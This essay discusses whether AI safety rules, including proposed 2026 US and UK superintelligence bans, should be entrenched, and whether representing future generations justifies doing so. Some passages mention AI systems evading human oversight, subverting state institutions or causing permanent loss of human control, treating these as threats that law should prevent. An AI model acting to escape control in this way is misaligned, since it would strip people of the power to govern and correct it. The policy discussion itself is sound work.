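# Representing future generations as a justification for entrenched AI safety rules

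## What is being proposed, and what entrenchment means

An entrenched rule is one that an ordinary legislative majority cannot repeal. Constitutions contain many such rules, mostly about elections, courts and basic rights. A newer question is whether safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) should also be entrenched. One argument for entrenching them appeals to future generations, meaning people not yet born. The worst AI catastrophes would be irreversible. Future people would have to live with the consequences, or would never be born because of them, and they have no vote on the decisions that might cause such a catastrophe.

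One proposal is a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought to the US Congress in September 2026. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it surpasses humans in cognitive ability, or if it is capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A new federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

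Suppose that Congress passes the ban, and ten years later a new majority wants to repeal it. That majority might think the ban was badly drafted from the start. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Or the new majority might want the technology. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," though Common Dreams, in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, judged that he did not know the technical meaning of "superintelligence". Either way, the people who want repeal have won an election, which in a democracy is normally enough to change the law, so stopping them would need a justification.

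The word "permanently" would not stop a later Congress from reversing the ban. Landes (2026) points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the ban is statutory, so another law could undo it. The two versions of the bill were still in committee after the November midterm elections. To protect the ban from a hostile majority, its supporters need something stronger than a statute, and they need a justification for it that doesn't come from that majority's own voters.

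### Catastrophes that nobody could correct

Most bad laws can be corrected. If repealing a bank regulation leads to a banking crisis, the legislature can restore the regulation. The argument for treating some AI rules differently starts from outcomes that can't be corrected. Here, an "irreversible AI catastrophe" means that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or permanent rule by a few.

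Loss of control is a vaguer idea than extinction. The most exact description of it may be in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British draft law written by ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit. The draft covers any AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Control is lost permanently if those bodies, or whatever replaces them, can never regain it. Under permanent rule by a few, humans remain in charge, but only a very small number of them. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that AI-driven surveillance and life extension might let dictators keep power for a very long time. Death and disloyal subordinates have ended many tyrannies,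 and these technologies could weaken both checks.

Permanence matters more than the number of deaths in defining an existential risk. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) adopts a standard definition of a global catastrophic risk as one that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable damage. It treats existential risks, which would end civilisation or the species, as a subset. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be among the worst events in history, but the survivors could still pass laws, including any they regretted repealing. In the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), Augustine Akah also includes permanence, defining an existential risk as a hypothetical event that could cause extinction or collapse civilisation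 "permanently and severely".

The basic argument for entrenchment rests on an asymmetry. If a legislature keeps a needless ban, it loses the technology's benefits in the meantime but can still lift the ban later. If it lifts a necessary ban, it may never get a chance to correct the mistake. The asymmetry is real, but keeping a ban could also cause irreversible losses. The benefits forgone during a long ban could include saved lives, and a regime strong enough to enforce the ban against everyone might also make permanent rule by a few easier. Barrett and Schmidt raise a related worry that a government that declares a perpetual emergency for the sake of the future invites abuse of power and long-term totalitarian capture.

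By 2026, officials were taking at least the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but they had not agreed on what to do about it. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a debate in January 2026 on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He called these potential future risks. Eight months later, the British government declined to support a ban on superintelligence but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Some people in the industry go much further. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the sponsors of the American bill that the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. He was endorsing the bill,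 so his view doesn't show what his colleagues think on average, and estimates of the probability differ enormously.

### Degrees of entrenchment

Entrenchment comes in degrees. The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | What a later majority needs for repeal | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | A majority vote, plus a president's or governor's signature in some systems | Acts of the UK Parliament |
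| Delay or repeated votes | The same majority twice, with time or an election in between | Sweden's constitution: two votes in parliament with a general election between them |
| Supermajority | More than half, often two-thirds | Germany's constitution: two-thirds of both chambers |
| Referendum | The voters' approval as well as the legislature's | Australia's constitution: a majority of all voters, and a majority in at least four of the six states |
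| Treaty | Withdrawal under the treaty's terms, or the other parties' consent | The ban on mining in Antarctica, which until 2048 only the unanimous consultative parties can change |
| Unamendable clause | No lawful route short of replacing the constitution | Germany's guarantee of human dignity |

These devices constrain a majority in different ways. A delay postpones repeal until after the next election, when a majority that still wants it can have it. A supermajority rule gives a minority a veto. In a German Bundestag of 630 members, 211 can keep a constitutional rule that the other 419 want to repeal. A referendum takes the final decision away from politicians and can be very hard to win. Australians approved 8 of the 45 constitutional amendments that governments put to them between 1901 and 2023. Under some constitutions, courts can also strike down a repeal that the legislature has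 passed if it breaches a constitutional duty.

Treaties are hard to place in this order. The Antarctic mining ban is about as hard to change as any rule in the world. It is also the nearest precedent for what the opponents of superintelligence want, since it bans a whole class of activity before anyone has begun it on a commercial scale. But many treaties allow a country to withdraw. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 by giving six months' notice, with no vote in Congress. Such a treaty may be easier to leave than an ordinary statute is to repeal.

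It also matters who entrenches a rule. A two-thirds majority that adopts a rule only two-thirds can repeal holds its successors to the threshold it met itself. A bare majority that did the same would deny later bare majorities the power it had just used. In Britain and the United States, the usual doctrine is that a legislature cannot entrench a rule by statute, because it cannot bind its successors. An American ban that a later Congress could not repeal would need a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both houses and the agreement of 38 of the 50 states. A ban with that much support might be in little danger of repeal at first, but support can fade, and entrenchment is meant to keep the ban in force after it does.

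Entrenchment is contentious because it makes rules harder to repeal. Barrett and Schmidt report political theorist Ludvig Beckman's view that present governments cannot rule over future people, because future people can repeal or modify any law we pass now. His argument works well for ordinary statutes, but it gets weaker as laws become harder to repeal.

### AI law at the end of 2026

The best-known AI statutes have no such protection. The most extensive of them, the European Union's AI Act, was readily changed by an ordinary procedure. Its duties for "high-risk" AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments under Article 114, the EU's general basis for single-market law, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament approved them on 16 June by 423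 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties were due to apply. It was the first formal set of amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

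The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same law banned AI tools that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, so easy amendment let lawmakers tighten the rules as well as delay them. The postponed rules mostly concern uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, not catastrophic risks. EU law is also slightly harder to change than the word "ordinary" suggests, because only the Commission can normally propose a law and the Council needs the support of 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the population. Still, the Omnibus shows that a legislature can postpone a central part of a flagship AI law within nine months, before that part has ever applied.

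In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent audits, while California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026, compares the three). All three laws work mainly through disclosure and procedure. Each state's legislature could repeal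 its law through the same process it used to pass it.

Congress could also override state AI safety rules. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Valid federal law prevails over state constitutions as well as state statutes, so writing the RAISE Act into New York's constitution would protect it from the state legislature but not from Congress.

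The proposed bans on superintelligence are ordinary legislation too, and neither has good prospects. The Los Angeles Times gave the Sanders and Casar bill long odds in the Congress that received it. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's draft as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law. The sponsors look to treaties rather than constitutions for lasting rules, so constitutional entrenchment remains theoretical, at least for these campaigns. The American bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, and the British draft lists progress towards such an agreement among its purposes. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, had pressed the government on an international moratorium in January (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

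Definitions may need correcting, which is a practical reason to be careful about what to entrench. An early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. When they unveiled the bill, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. The drafters made this large change to the scope of a criminal offence while the bill was still a draft. Had the first wording gone into a constitution, correcting it would have taken another amendment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, a think-tank report on the three state laws, similarly prefers mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. ControlAI's draft leaves much of the technical detail to ministerial regulations and would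 require ministers to review the reasoning behind their safety precautions at least every six months. An entrenched rule would probably need the same division, with a short entrenched prohibition and thresholds that are easy to change. Whoever sets the thresholds would then hold much of the real power.

### Representation as a reason and as an office

People who defend such rules often say that future generations need "representation", which can mean either a reason for a rule or an office. Legislators who ban superintelligence partly because of what it might do to people not yet born represent those people in a loose sense, by giving weight to their interests. A proxy representative, such as a commissioner for future generations, is a person or body that the living appoint to speak for people who cannot appoint anyone. Wales and Hungary have both created such an office. Jones and colleagues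 find that the powers of offices like these range from research and advocacy to delaying or blocking legislation.

A law can be justified by the interests of future generations even if no office represents them. Laws against child labour are justified by children's interests, whether or not a country has a children's commissioner. Jones and colleagues themselves recommend a measure of this sort for Britain, which would require the explanatory note for every government bill to set out the bill's long-term risks. Legislators would then have to be told about risks to future people, but nobody would be appointed to speak for those people.

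Entrenching a rule is a separate choice from creating an office to represent future people. A constitution could forbid superintelligence for the sake of future people and leave the ordinary courts to enforce the ban. Parliament could also appoint a commissioner for future people by a statute that the next parliament could repeal. The two choices are combined if, for instance, no legislature may lift the ban without the commissioner's consent. An argument that succeeds for one of these arrangements may fail for another. For example, showing that future people's interests count does not by itself show that an official should be able to block a vote on their behalf.

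An office that claims to represent future generations can be tested by whether it has a mandate from them, a test that doesn't apply to reasons that appeal to their interests. A mandate ordinarily has two parts. The first is authorisation, which means that the people represented choose the representative, usually by election, and so give that person the right to act in their name. The second is accountability, which means that they can demand an explanation afterwards and remove a representative who has served them badly. A member of parliament has a mandate even from constituents who voted for somebody else, since they took part in the same election and can vote again at the next. Children alive today are a partial exception. They cannot vote, but they can complain, and most will reach voting age while many of the politicians who decided for them are still around to answer for it. People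 not yet born can neither choose a representative nor dismiss one. Barrett and Schmidt observe that democratic accountability generally runs to present citizens. A commissioner for future generations is also accountable to present citizens, whose representatives appoint and fund the commissioner and can abolish the post.

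## The argument that people affected by AI decisions need a representative now

When a government plans an airport, the people who live under the flight path expect a say. Political theorists generalise that expectation as the affected-interests principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. One argument for representing future generations extends the principle to people not yet born. Applied to AI, and carried as far as entrenchment, it has five steps:

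1. Everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it.
2. Decisions that legislatures make now about AI significantly affect future people.
3. Future people cannot speak in those decisions.
4. So somebody must represent their interests when legislatures decide.
5. Where the harm would be irreversible, advice is too weak, because a majority can ignore it and nobody can correct the result. The protection must bind the majority.

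If all of this holds, legislatures should put rules against irreversible AI catastrophes beyond the reach of an ordinary majority.

The third premise needs little defence. The Brundtland Report, published by a UN commission on environment and development in 1987, said that "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power". Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey quote this line in *Enfranchising the future* as an early statement of the problem.

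The first premise is most plausible in a modest form. Ekeli (2009), in *Constitutional Experiments*, applies it to decisions that seriously affect people's living conditions and life prospects. He thinks the claim to a say is strongest when basic interests are at stake and people are vulnerable to domination by others. The AI catastrophes at issue would meet both conditions. But he holds that other considerations can outweigh the principle, and concludes that future people ought to have representation only if it is possible and, all things considered, desirable.

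The second premise depends on what counts as being affected. Somebody who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent might deny that lifting a ban will "probably" harm a person born in 2090. This objection hardly matters, because the decision will almost certainly affect her in some way, and Ekeli counts exposure to a serious risk as well as actual harm. But keeping the ban affects her too, perhaps by denying her a medicine, so the argument so far doesn't settle which way her representative should vote.

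Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey distinguish two reasons why she should have a representative rather than just a claim to decent treatment. One is that representation is a means to justice between generations, in which case a different means would do if it worked better. The other is democratic legitimacy, on which a decision that shuts out the people it affects is defective even if it turns out well for them. The numbered argument depends on the second reason, which is harder to defend. In *The Semi-Future Democracy*, Santos Campos (2024) doubts that ideas like representation apply to people whose lives never overlap with ours. He proposes a "backward-looking test", in which we think of ourselves as the future people of earlier generations and consider, for example, whether past dictators represented us when they spoke about their nation's future. His students divide on such questions even when they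 agree that we have duties to future people. It seems much more natural to say that people in 1900 should have left us a habitable country than that they should have reserved seats for us in parliament. The test doesn't refute the fourth premise, but it suggests that our duties to future people are easier to defend than their claim to a representative.

### From a say to a binding rule

The fifth premise moves from giving future people a voice to entrenching a rule, and the affected-interests principle doesn't justify that step. People who have a say in a decision can normally still lose. The residents under the flight path may speak and vote against the airport and still get it. If future people have the same kind of say, someone speaks and perhaps even votes for them, but the majority may still repeal the AI ban. An entrenched rule gives them more than a say, because it decides the outcome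 in advance, in their supposed favour.

The best reply is that some catastrophes are irreversible. People accept losing an ordinary vote partly because they can campaign again and win the next one, which the victims of an irreversible catastrophe can't do. I think most people would accept that as a reason for special caution, but it would be just as good a reason if every victim were alive today and had voted.

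The absence of future people does add some support for entrenchment. Constitutions entrench the rights of unpopular minorities because a majority can override them with little harm to itself, and future people are worse placed than any minority because they can't protest, sue or vote the government out. So the fifth premise is best read as an analogy with a bill of rights. The argument then also requires that majorities are likely to neglect future people and that we know which rule protects them. We can ban torture with some confidence that no minority will later want it allowed, but it is harder to be confident that future people will want the AI rules we choose.

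The number of future people can't replace the fifth premise either. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, expect future generations to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. If a proxy cast one vote for each future person, the living could never outvote it. Nobody seriously proposes this, but a few reserved seats would rarely be enough to stop a repeal. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey list how much weight representatives of the future should have as an open question.

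Even if advice is too weak, it also doesn't follow that the protection must be binding, because a legislature has several options between merely hearing advice and giving up the decision.

### Ekeli's power to delay

Ekeli would give a minority of at least one-third of elected legislators two procedural rights. They could demand that a bill wait until after the next general election if they believe it could seriously harm future people, or they could demand a referendum, held one to two years later. He calls these submajority rules because fewer than half the members can use them.

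Suppose a parliament of 300 members has inherited an AI ban, which 170 of them want to repeal. Any 100 of the other 130 can ask to delay the repeal, but they must first present a prima facie case (one good enough to need an answer) that repeal could seriously harm future people. The burden of proof then shifts to the members who reject that case, and a group of them can challenge it in a constitutional court. Ekeli suggests requiring a tenth of the parliament for this, which is 30 members here. The court can refuse the delay if it finds the case unconvincing. Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, adds that it can also refuse if it suspects the minority of using the rule for strategic reasons.

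If the objection survives, the ban stays in force until voters have elected a new parliament. The ban then ends if at least 151 of the new members want repeal. If the minority had chosen a referendum instead, a simple majority of voters would have decided. A two-thirds rule for repeal would let 101 members of this parliament keep the ban for as long as they held their seats, whereas Ekeli's rules would let 100 members keep it only until the next election, which might be four months or four years away.

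This is the mildest form of entrenchment, and it avoids much of the usual complaint about entrenched rules because the people who use the power have won seats in an ordinary election and a majority still makes the final decision. Ekeli argues that democratic legitimacy has never required immediate and unlimited control by majorities. A majority that must defend its plan through an election campaign also shows more respect for the people it affects. He expects some of the benefit to come before anyone invokes the rules. To avoid a delay, a majority that wanted to lift the ban might offer a strict licensing system instead, hoping to satisfy the objectors.

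For irreversible catastrophes, though, delaying a repeal protects future people only if something changes in the meantime, because a disaster that follows a repeal in the fifth year is as final as one that follows a repeal in the first. Voters might reconsider, or researchers might learn more about whether the technology can be controlled, which is a realistic hope in a field that changes so much within a parliamentary term. Ekeli leaves open how far his rules would produce decisions that give more weight to the future.

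Ekeli also designed his rules for bills, which creates problems when they are applied to AI. The danger may come from companies that build a system while no law forbids it. A minority can't delay a law that nobody has proposed, so the rules can't produce a ban, though they can help to keep one. They also wouldn't apply when a minister raises a technical threshold by regulation, because that doesn't require a bill. When a majority does propose a ban, a third of the members could delay it by arguing that future people need the technology. Ekeli accepts disagreements of this kind, and his own example is a majority that wants more nuclear power to limit climate change and a minority that fears the risks to later generations. He replies that his rules only prolong the debate. But if companies are racing to build the technology, they may finish it during a longer debate, before a ban can pass.

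Finally, the rules do nothing against a repeal that has more than two-thirds support. Ekeli concedes that a permanent short-sighted majority of that size would seriously undermine the value of his scheme.

### Advice, and a second chamber

John and MacAskill start from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is enormously important because so many people will live in it. They think governments could adopt three of their four proposed reforms right away. Independent research institutes inside government would report on long-term trends. "Futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot to serve for about two years, would advise on behalf of future generations. Legislators would have to publish a "posterity impact statement" for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years.

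These reforms would leave a majority that wanted to repeal an AI ban better informed and more exposed to criticism, but still free to repeal it. A tougher version of the impact statement would make legislators pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expect a bill to do. That might work for a bill that shifts pension costs onto later taxpayers, but not for one that raises the risk of extinction, because no insurer could pay the claim and no one would be alive to make it.

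Their fourth reform would fully satisfy the fifth premise. A new upper house would have the sole task of looking after future generations, and no bill could become law without its consent. Most members would be citizens chosen by lot, with some drawn from among experts. Their pensions would depend on how well their decisions turned out decades later. If the lower house voted to repeal the AI ban and the upper house refused, the ban would stand.

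A general veto of this kind protects whatever law already exists, so if there is no ban yet, requiring both houses to agree makes it harder to pass one. The pensions also don't encourage caution about extinction, because no one would be left to withhold them. If the upper house approves a repeal with a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, then in nineteen cases out of twenty its members collect the same pensions as a more careful house would, or larger ones if the technology brings prosperity. John and MacAskill call the proposal speculative and say it would need a culture more oriented to the long term than any modern nation has.

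Jones and colleagues write about extreme technological risks, a subject closer to AI, and reach more cautious conclusions. They expect countries to neglect global risks even if voters aren't foolish, because a country that reduces such a risk bears the cost while the benefits go to the whole world, including people who don't exist yet. Each country therefore has an incentive to do too little. Yet they advise against giving representatives of future generations substantive powers in Britain, "at least initially". They proposed an all-party parliamentary group, which MPs and peers set up in 2017, and later a joint committee of both houses to check every government bill against future people's interests, as an existing committee does for human rights. They reject the philosopher Rupert Read's idea of a third house of guardians, chosen by lot and armed with a veto, because institutions with vetoes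 have not lasted.

Jones and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. Politicians tolerate weak institutions, which can't do what future people need, and abolish strong ones. The fifth premise could still be true, since a protection can be necessary even if it is politically out of reach. But the dilemma is a reason against responding to the premise with a powerful office, because an office can't protect anyone if using its veto gets it abolished. Jones and colleagues also suggest that a British Bill of Rights should include rights for future generations, which may be another way to protect them. Statutes about rights are politically awkward to repeal, and in time repeal might become practically impossible. The statute would then be entrenched by its reputation, which would take years to build.

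### From climate to AI

Most of this literature grew out of environmental politics. Ekeli's examples in 2009 were natural resources, biodiversity, biotechnology and nuclear energy. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues still take climate change as their main case in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (2026). They argue that present systems of government handle long-term problems badly, mainly because of electoral cycles, political incentives and the difficulty of knowing exactly what future people's interests are.

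*Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024) calls for assessing AI with a "multigenerational" bioethics, which gives weight to future people's interests as well as present people's. Jones and colleagues go further and recommend that any institution for future generations have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology as well as the environment.

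Applying the argument to AI instead of climate strengthens one premise and weakens another. Greenhouse gases build up through many decisions over decades, so an adviser who loses a debate this year can usually try again next year, though some of the damage is permanent. A decision to allow superintelligence might leave much less time to reconsider, which makes the fifth premise more pressing. But we know roughly what climate change does to people and which policies would limit it. We have no comparable agreement about AI, so a representative of future people would have to guess which rule serves them.

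### A Rawlsian argument against requiring democracy

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons make a more radical argument based on John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls held that just principles are the ones that imaginary "parties" would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or generation. The parties must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Rawls argued that they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote for everyone.

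Porter and Gibbons accept the set-up but dispute the result. The parties know general facts about the world, including that some risks could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that made those risks harder to reduce. The parties also know that, according to Porter and Gibbons, voters in democracies are often ignorant and often irrational, and democratic governments favour the short term. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always keeps existential risk as low as possible. Since nobody knows which system would, the parties have reason to let societies experiment rather than make democracy a requirement of justice.

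Porter and Gibbons argue that existential risk would be among the parties' most important concerns, though not necessarily the first. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk over the next century is about one in six, and think the parties would still care greatly if the true figure were ten times lower. They claim only that the parties have a significant reason, which others might outweigh, to drop the requirement of democracy.

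Even so, this goes well beyond an entrenched AI rule, which limits what voters can do but leaves their votes equal. Porter and Gibbons would permit systems in which votes are unequal or don't exist, such as rule by the better informed ("epistocracy") or by citizens chosen by lot ("lottocracy"), provided that these systems respect the other basic liberties. They have little faith in the milder reforms, and warn that a constitution with protections for future generations might merely "replace ignorant and irrational short-termism with ignorant and irrational long-termism." Their argument is awkward support for entrenchment. If voters are too ill-informed to manage existential risk, they may also be too ill-informed to choose the right AI rule to entrench. And if we should experiment to find out which institutions work, locking one in seems premature.

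One Rawlsian answer is to keep democracy as a requirement and leave AI to the constitution, which is roughly what the advocates of entrenchment want. In Rawls's theory, the parties choose only the basic principles. Delegates then write a constitution, and they may limit majorities through courts and supermajority rules if that makes other liberties more secure. Porter and Gibbons reply that existing constitutions vary widely, yet most democracies do next to nothing about existential risk. But few constitutions contain anything designed to address it, so their record is weak evidence of what a constitution written with these risks in mind could achieve.

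A second answer is that an equal vote matters for more than its results, because it marks each citizen as an equal. Rawls's main argument for equal political liberty is of this kind, and Porter and Gibbons don't weigh it. A third answer is that their reasoning would count against too many other liberties. One could equally doubt that a free press always minimises existential risk, which would give the parties a reason to drop that requirement as well. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that other liberties might need revision if they also hinder minimising risk. Many readers will take this as a sign that mere doubt about whether a liberty minimises risk shouldn't count for much.

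AI also raises a specific difficulty, because the parties may rely only on facts that are well established and uncontroversial. Porter and Gibbons count nuclear war, asteroid impacts and engineered pandemics among the established risks, but say it is still debatable whether AI with misaligned values poses an existential risk at all. On Porter and Gibbons's account, the parties could therefore reason from the risk of engineered pandemics but not yet from the risk of misaligned AI.

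### Everyone affected, or only those whom the law binds

The affected-interests principle is difficult to apply even to people alive today, let alone to future generations. An interest-rate decision in Washington, for example, affects borrowers in dozens of countries. The political theorist Robert Goodin, who defends the principle, accepted in 2007 that taking it seriously would give practically everyone in the world a say in practically every decision. Critics treat that as a refutation, but Goodin saw it as a reason to rethink how much any one country should decide alone.

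The obvious repair is to raise the threshold so that only threats to basic interests count. That would exclude decisions about airports and interest rates, but a decision that risks human extinction threatens everybody, so it would still give every living person a say. Ekeli concedes in a footnote that his reasoning also supports a voice for foreigners whom a decision significantly affects, but adds that they and their governments have some opportunity to influence it, while future people have none. But Malawi has much less opportunity than China to influence American AI policy. A country that entrenched an AI rule on behalf of future people, without consulting billions of living people who can speak for themselves, would be applying the principle very selectively. If the principle supports any lasting AI rule, it supports a treaty more naturally than a national constitution.

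Other theorists start from the narrower principle that only people subject to a law's authority or coercion are entitled to a say in it. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey attribute a version of this to Beckman, who holds that present policies affect future people but don't legally bind them. They also note that most writers hold the broader view. Under the narrower principle, someone born in 2090 has no claim to be represented in a vote to lift an AI ban, even if the result is very bad for her.

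That sounds callous, but the view doesn't imply that she is owed nothing. A town that poisons a river wrongs the people downstream, and it owes them clean water, not seats on the town council. Legislators may likewise have a strict duty not to gamble with the lives of future people, whether or not anyone can claim to speak for them. This is the justice-based answer again. It can justify an AI ban, including an entrenched one if entrenchment makes future people safer. But the case then depends on the ban's results, and future people's lack of a vote matters only so far as it leads the living to neglect them.

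The narrower principle may even count against entrenchment. Beckman's reassurance that future people can repeal our laws is weakest for an entrenched ban. If engineers found a safe way to build superintelligence in 2090, most people then alive might want to lift the ban but be unable to. They would be subject to a law in which they had no say, which is wrong under the narrower principle. Supporters of the ban can answer that a repeal which led to permanent rule by a few would leave later people subject to something far worse. But the objection to that outcome is that later people would have lost the power to govern themselves, and one can make it without claiming that anyone represents them today.

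## The argument that the living hold self-government in trust

A trustee who looks after a child's inheritance has to hand it over intact, but doesn't have to know what the child will one day want to buy. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, thinks the living similarly hold self-government in trust for later citizens, meaning the ability of a people to make collective decisions and hold officials to account. He calls this view democratic trusteeship. It offers a second way to justify entrenched AI rules, one that doesn't require anyone to claim to know what future people would vote for.

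Claims to know what future people will want are hard to defend. Thompson points out that we can't be confident that people in the distant future will want national parks, or even need renewable fuels. Their views about AI are even harder to guess. The people of 2090 might want to share their world with artificial minds, or they might find the idea repellent. They will also disagree with one another and with the people who come after them. Suppose that only a very advanced AI could design a medicine that would save many lives in 2060, but most of the danger from that AI would fall on people born after 2100. A commissioner for future generations would have to choose between these two groups without being able to consult either.

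Thompson treats this uncertainty as a reason for trusteeship. Because we don't know what later citizens will want, we should make sure they have a way to work it out among themselves. He allows that we can predict a few preferences, such as not wanting to live with toxic chemicals and foul air. But later citizens will still have to decide how to cope with the damage and what to give up to repair it, and they will need working institutions to do so.

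The modest version of his principle requires the living to leave their successors at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as they have. It adapts John Locke's condition that people who take land for themselves must leave "enough, and as good" for others. The demanding version requires each generation to maximise its successors' control, up to the point where it starts to lose control over its own decisions. An irreversible AI catastrophe would violate even the modest version, since it would leave later people with far less capacity than we have, or none.

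### Whether every generation needs to exist and to choose

Trusteeship seems to rest on the claim that any later generation, whatever its values, needs to exist and to be able to choose. The first need is less certain than it looks, because people who never exist don't need anything, and a trustee whose beneficiary is never born hasn't wronged anybody. Thompson assumes that there will be a democratic state for future citizens to belong to. One could read his principle as a duty to keep the democratic process going, which extinction would end. That reading fits his wording, and he counts it as an advantage that the principle doesn't refer to particular individuals. But it leaves unclear whom we would wrong by letting the process end with us. The argument is stronger for permanent loss of control and permanent rule by a few, because the people who have lost their self-government in those cases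 are alive and can miss it.

The second half of the argument is stronger, because the ability to decide how to be governed is useful on almost any set of values. Some later societies may not value self-government. A devout one might believe that its laws come from God, and a contented one might be happy for wise machines to run everything. But people who have the ability to decide can still defer to a priest or a machine, and can stop if it goes badly. Without it, they are stuck with whatever arrangement they inherit.

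Under trusteeship, a generation may not hand power to AI forever, on behalf of its descendants as well as itself, even if it wants to. Trusteeship therefore isn't neutral between all possible values. I don't think this is a strong objection, because that generation would be deciding for people whose values it doesn't know.

### Why the argument suits AI

Most long-term policies, even bad ones, leave later people able to govern themselves, so a trustee of self-government usually has only an indirect reason to care about debt or emissions. A parliament that inherits huge debts can still raise taxes or default, and citizens of a much hotter country can still vote on sea walls. The damage may be terrible, though, and some of it may weaken democracy. Thompson warns that once citizens lose confidence in their form of government, it may be impossible to restore.

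Her direct reason to care about irreversible AI catastrophes is that they would end self-government. After a permanent loss of human control, a parliament might still meet and vote, but it couldn't make the AI systems comply. Under permanent rule by a few, most people would have no way to change the government. Extinction would leave no citizens at all. We can reach these conclusions without knowing anything about the tastes of people in 2090.

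The trusteeship argument doesn't require us to forecast what future generations will value, but somebody must still judge whether a given system could escape control and whether a ban would prevent it. Someone who thinks such systems are impossible can accept everything Thompson says and still see no reason for the ban.

Thompson's paper doesn't discuss AI, and his proposals are much weaker than an entrenched rule. He suggests appointing trustees, either as an independent commission or as an assembly of ordinary citizens, who could temporarily stop government actions that would seriously impair the future democratic process. An independent court would review each challenge, and the trustees could not overrule the legislature on their own authority. He also lists constitutional prohibitions among the things that can weaken later citizens' capacity to govern, and would let the trustees recommend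 a constitutional convention to revise outdated rules.

However, Thompson allows earlier majorities to constrain later ones when this is necessary to keep a majority "competent", by which he means able to express a settled and adequately informed judgment. That ability depends on the survival of the institutions that support at least a minimal democracy. A rule against AI systems that could destroy those institutions seems to qualify, though this extends his argument to a case he didn't consider. A broader rule would need another justification.

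### Conservation of options

Marcel Szabó reached a similar conclusion after serving as Hungary's ombudsman for future generations from 2012 to 2016. He later became a judge of the country's Constitutional Court. His *Representing the Interests of Present and Future Generations at the Same Time* argues that offices like the one he held should focus mainly on the "conservation of options", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss. He recommends this focus even though he reads Hungary's constitution as letting the ombudsman act on almost anything that affects the unborn, including education, health care and public debt. He thinks no country will ever let such an office act as a branch of government on behalf of future generations, and he prefers the narrower task partly because an office might be able to do it.

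He has in mind environmental options, such as biodiversity, clean air, soil and water. The idea extends naturally to self-government, because people need self-government to use their other options. A well-preserved forest, for example, is worth less to citizens who have no say in what happens to it.

Szabó thinks future generations can have rights or interests as a group, even though we can't know which individuals will be born, because the birth of a next generation is nearly certain given present scientific knowledge. If AI could cause human extinction, we can no longer safely assume that a next generation will be born.

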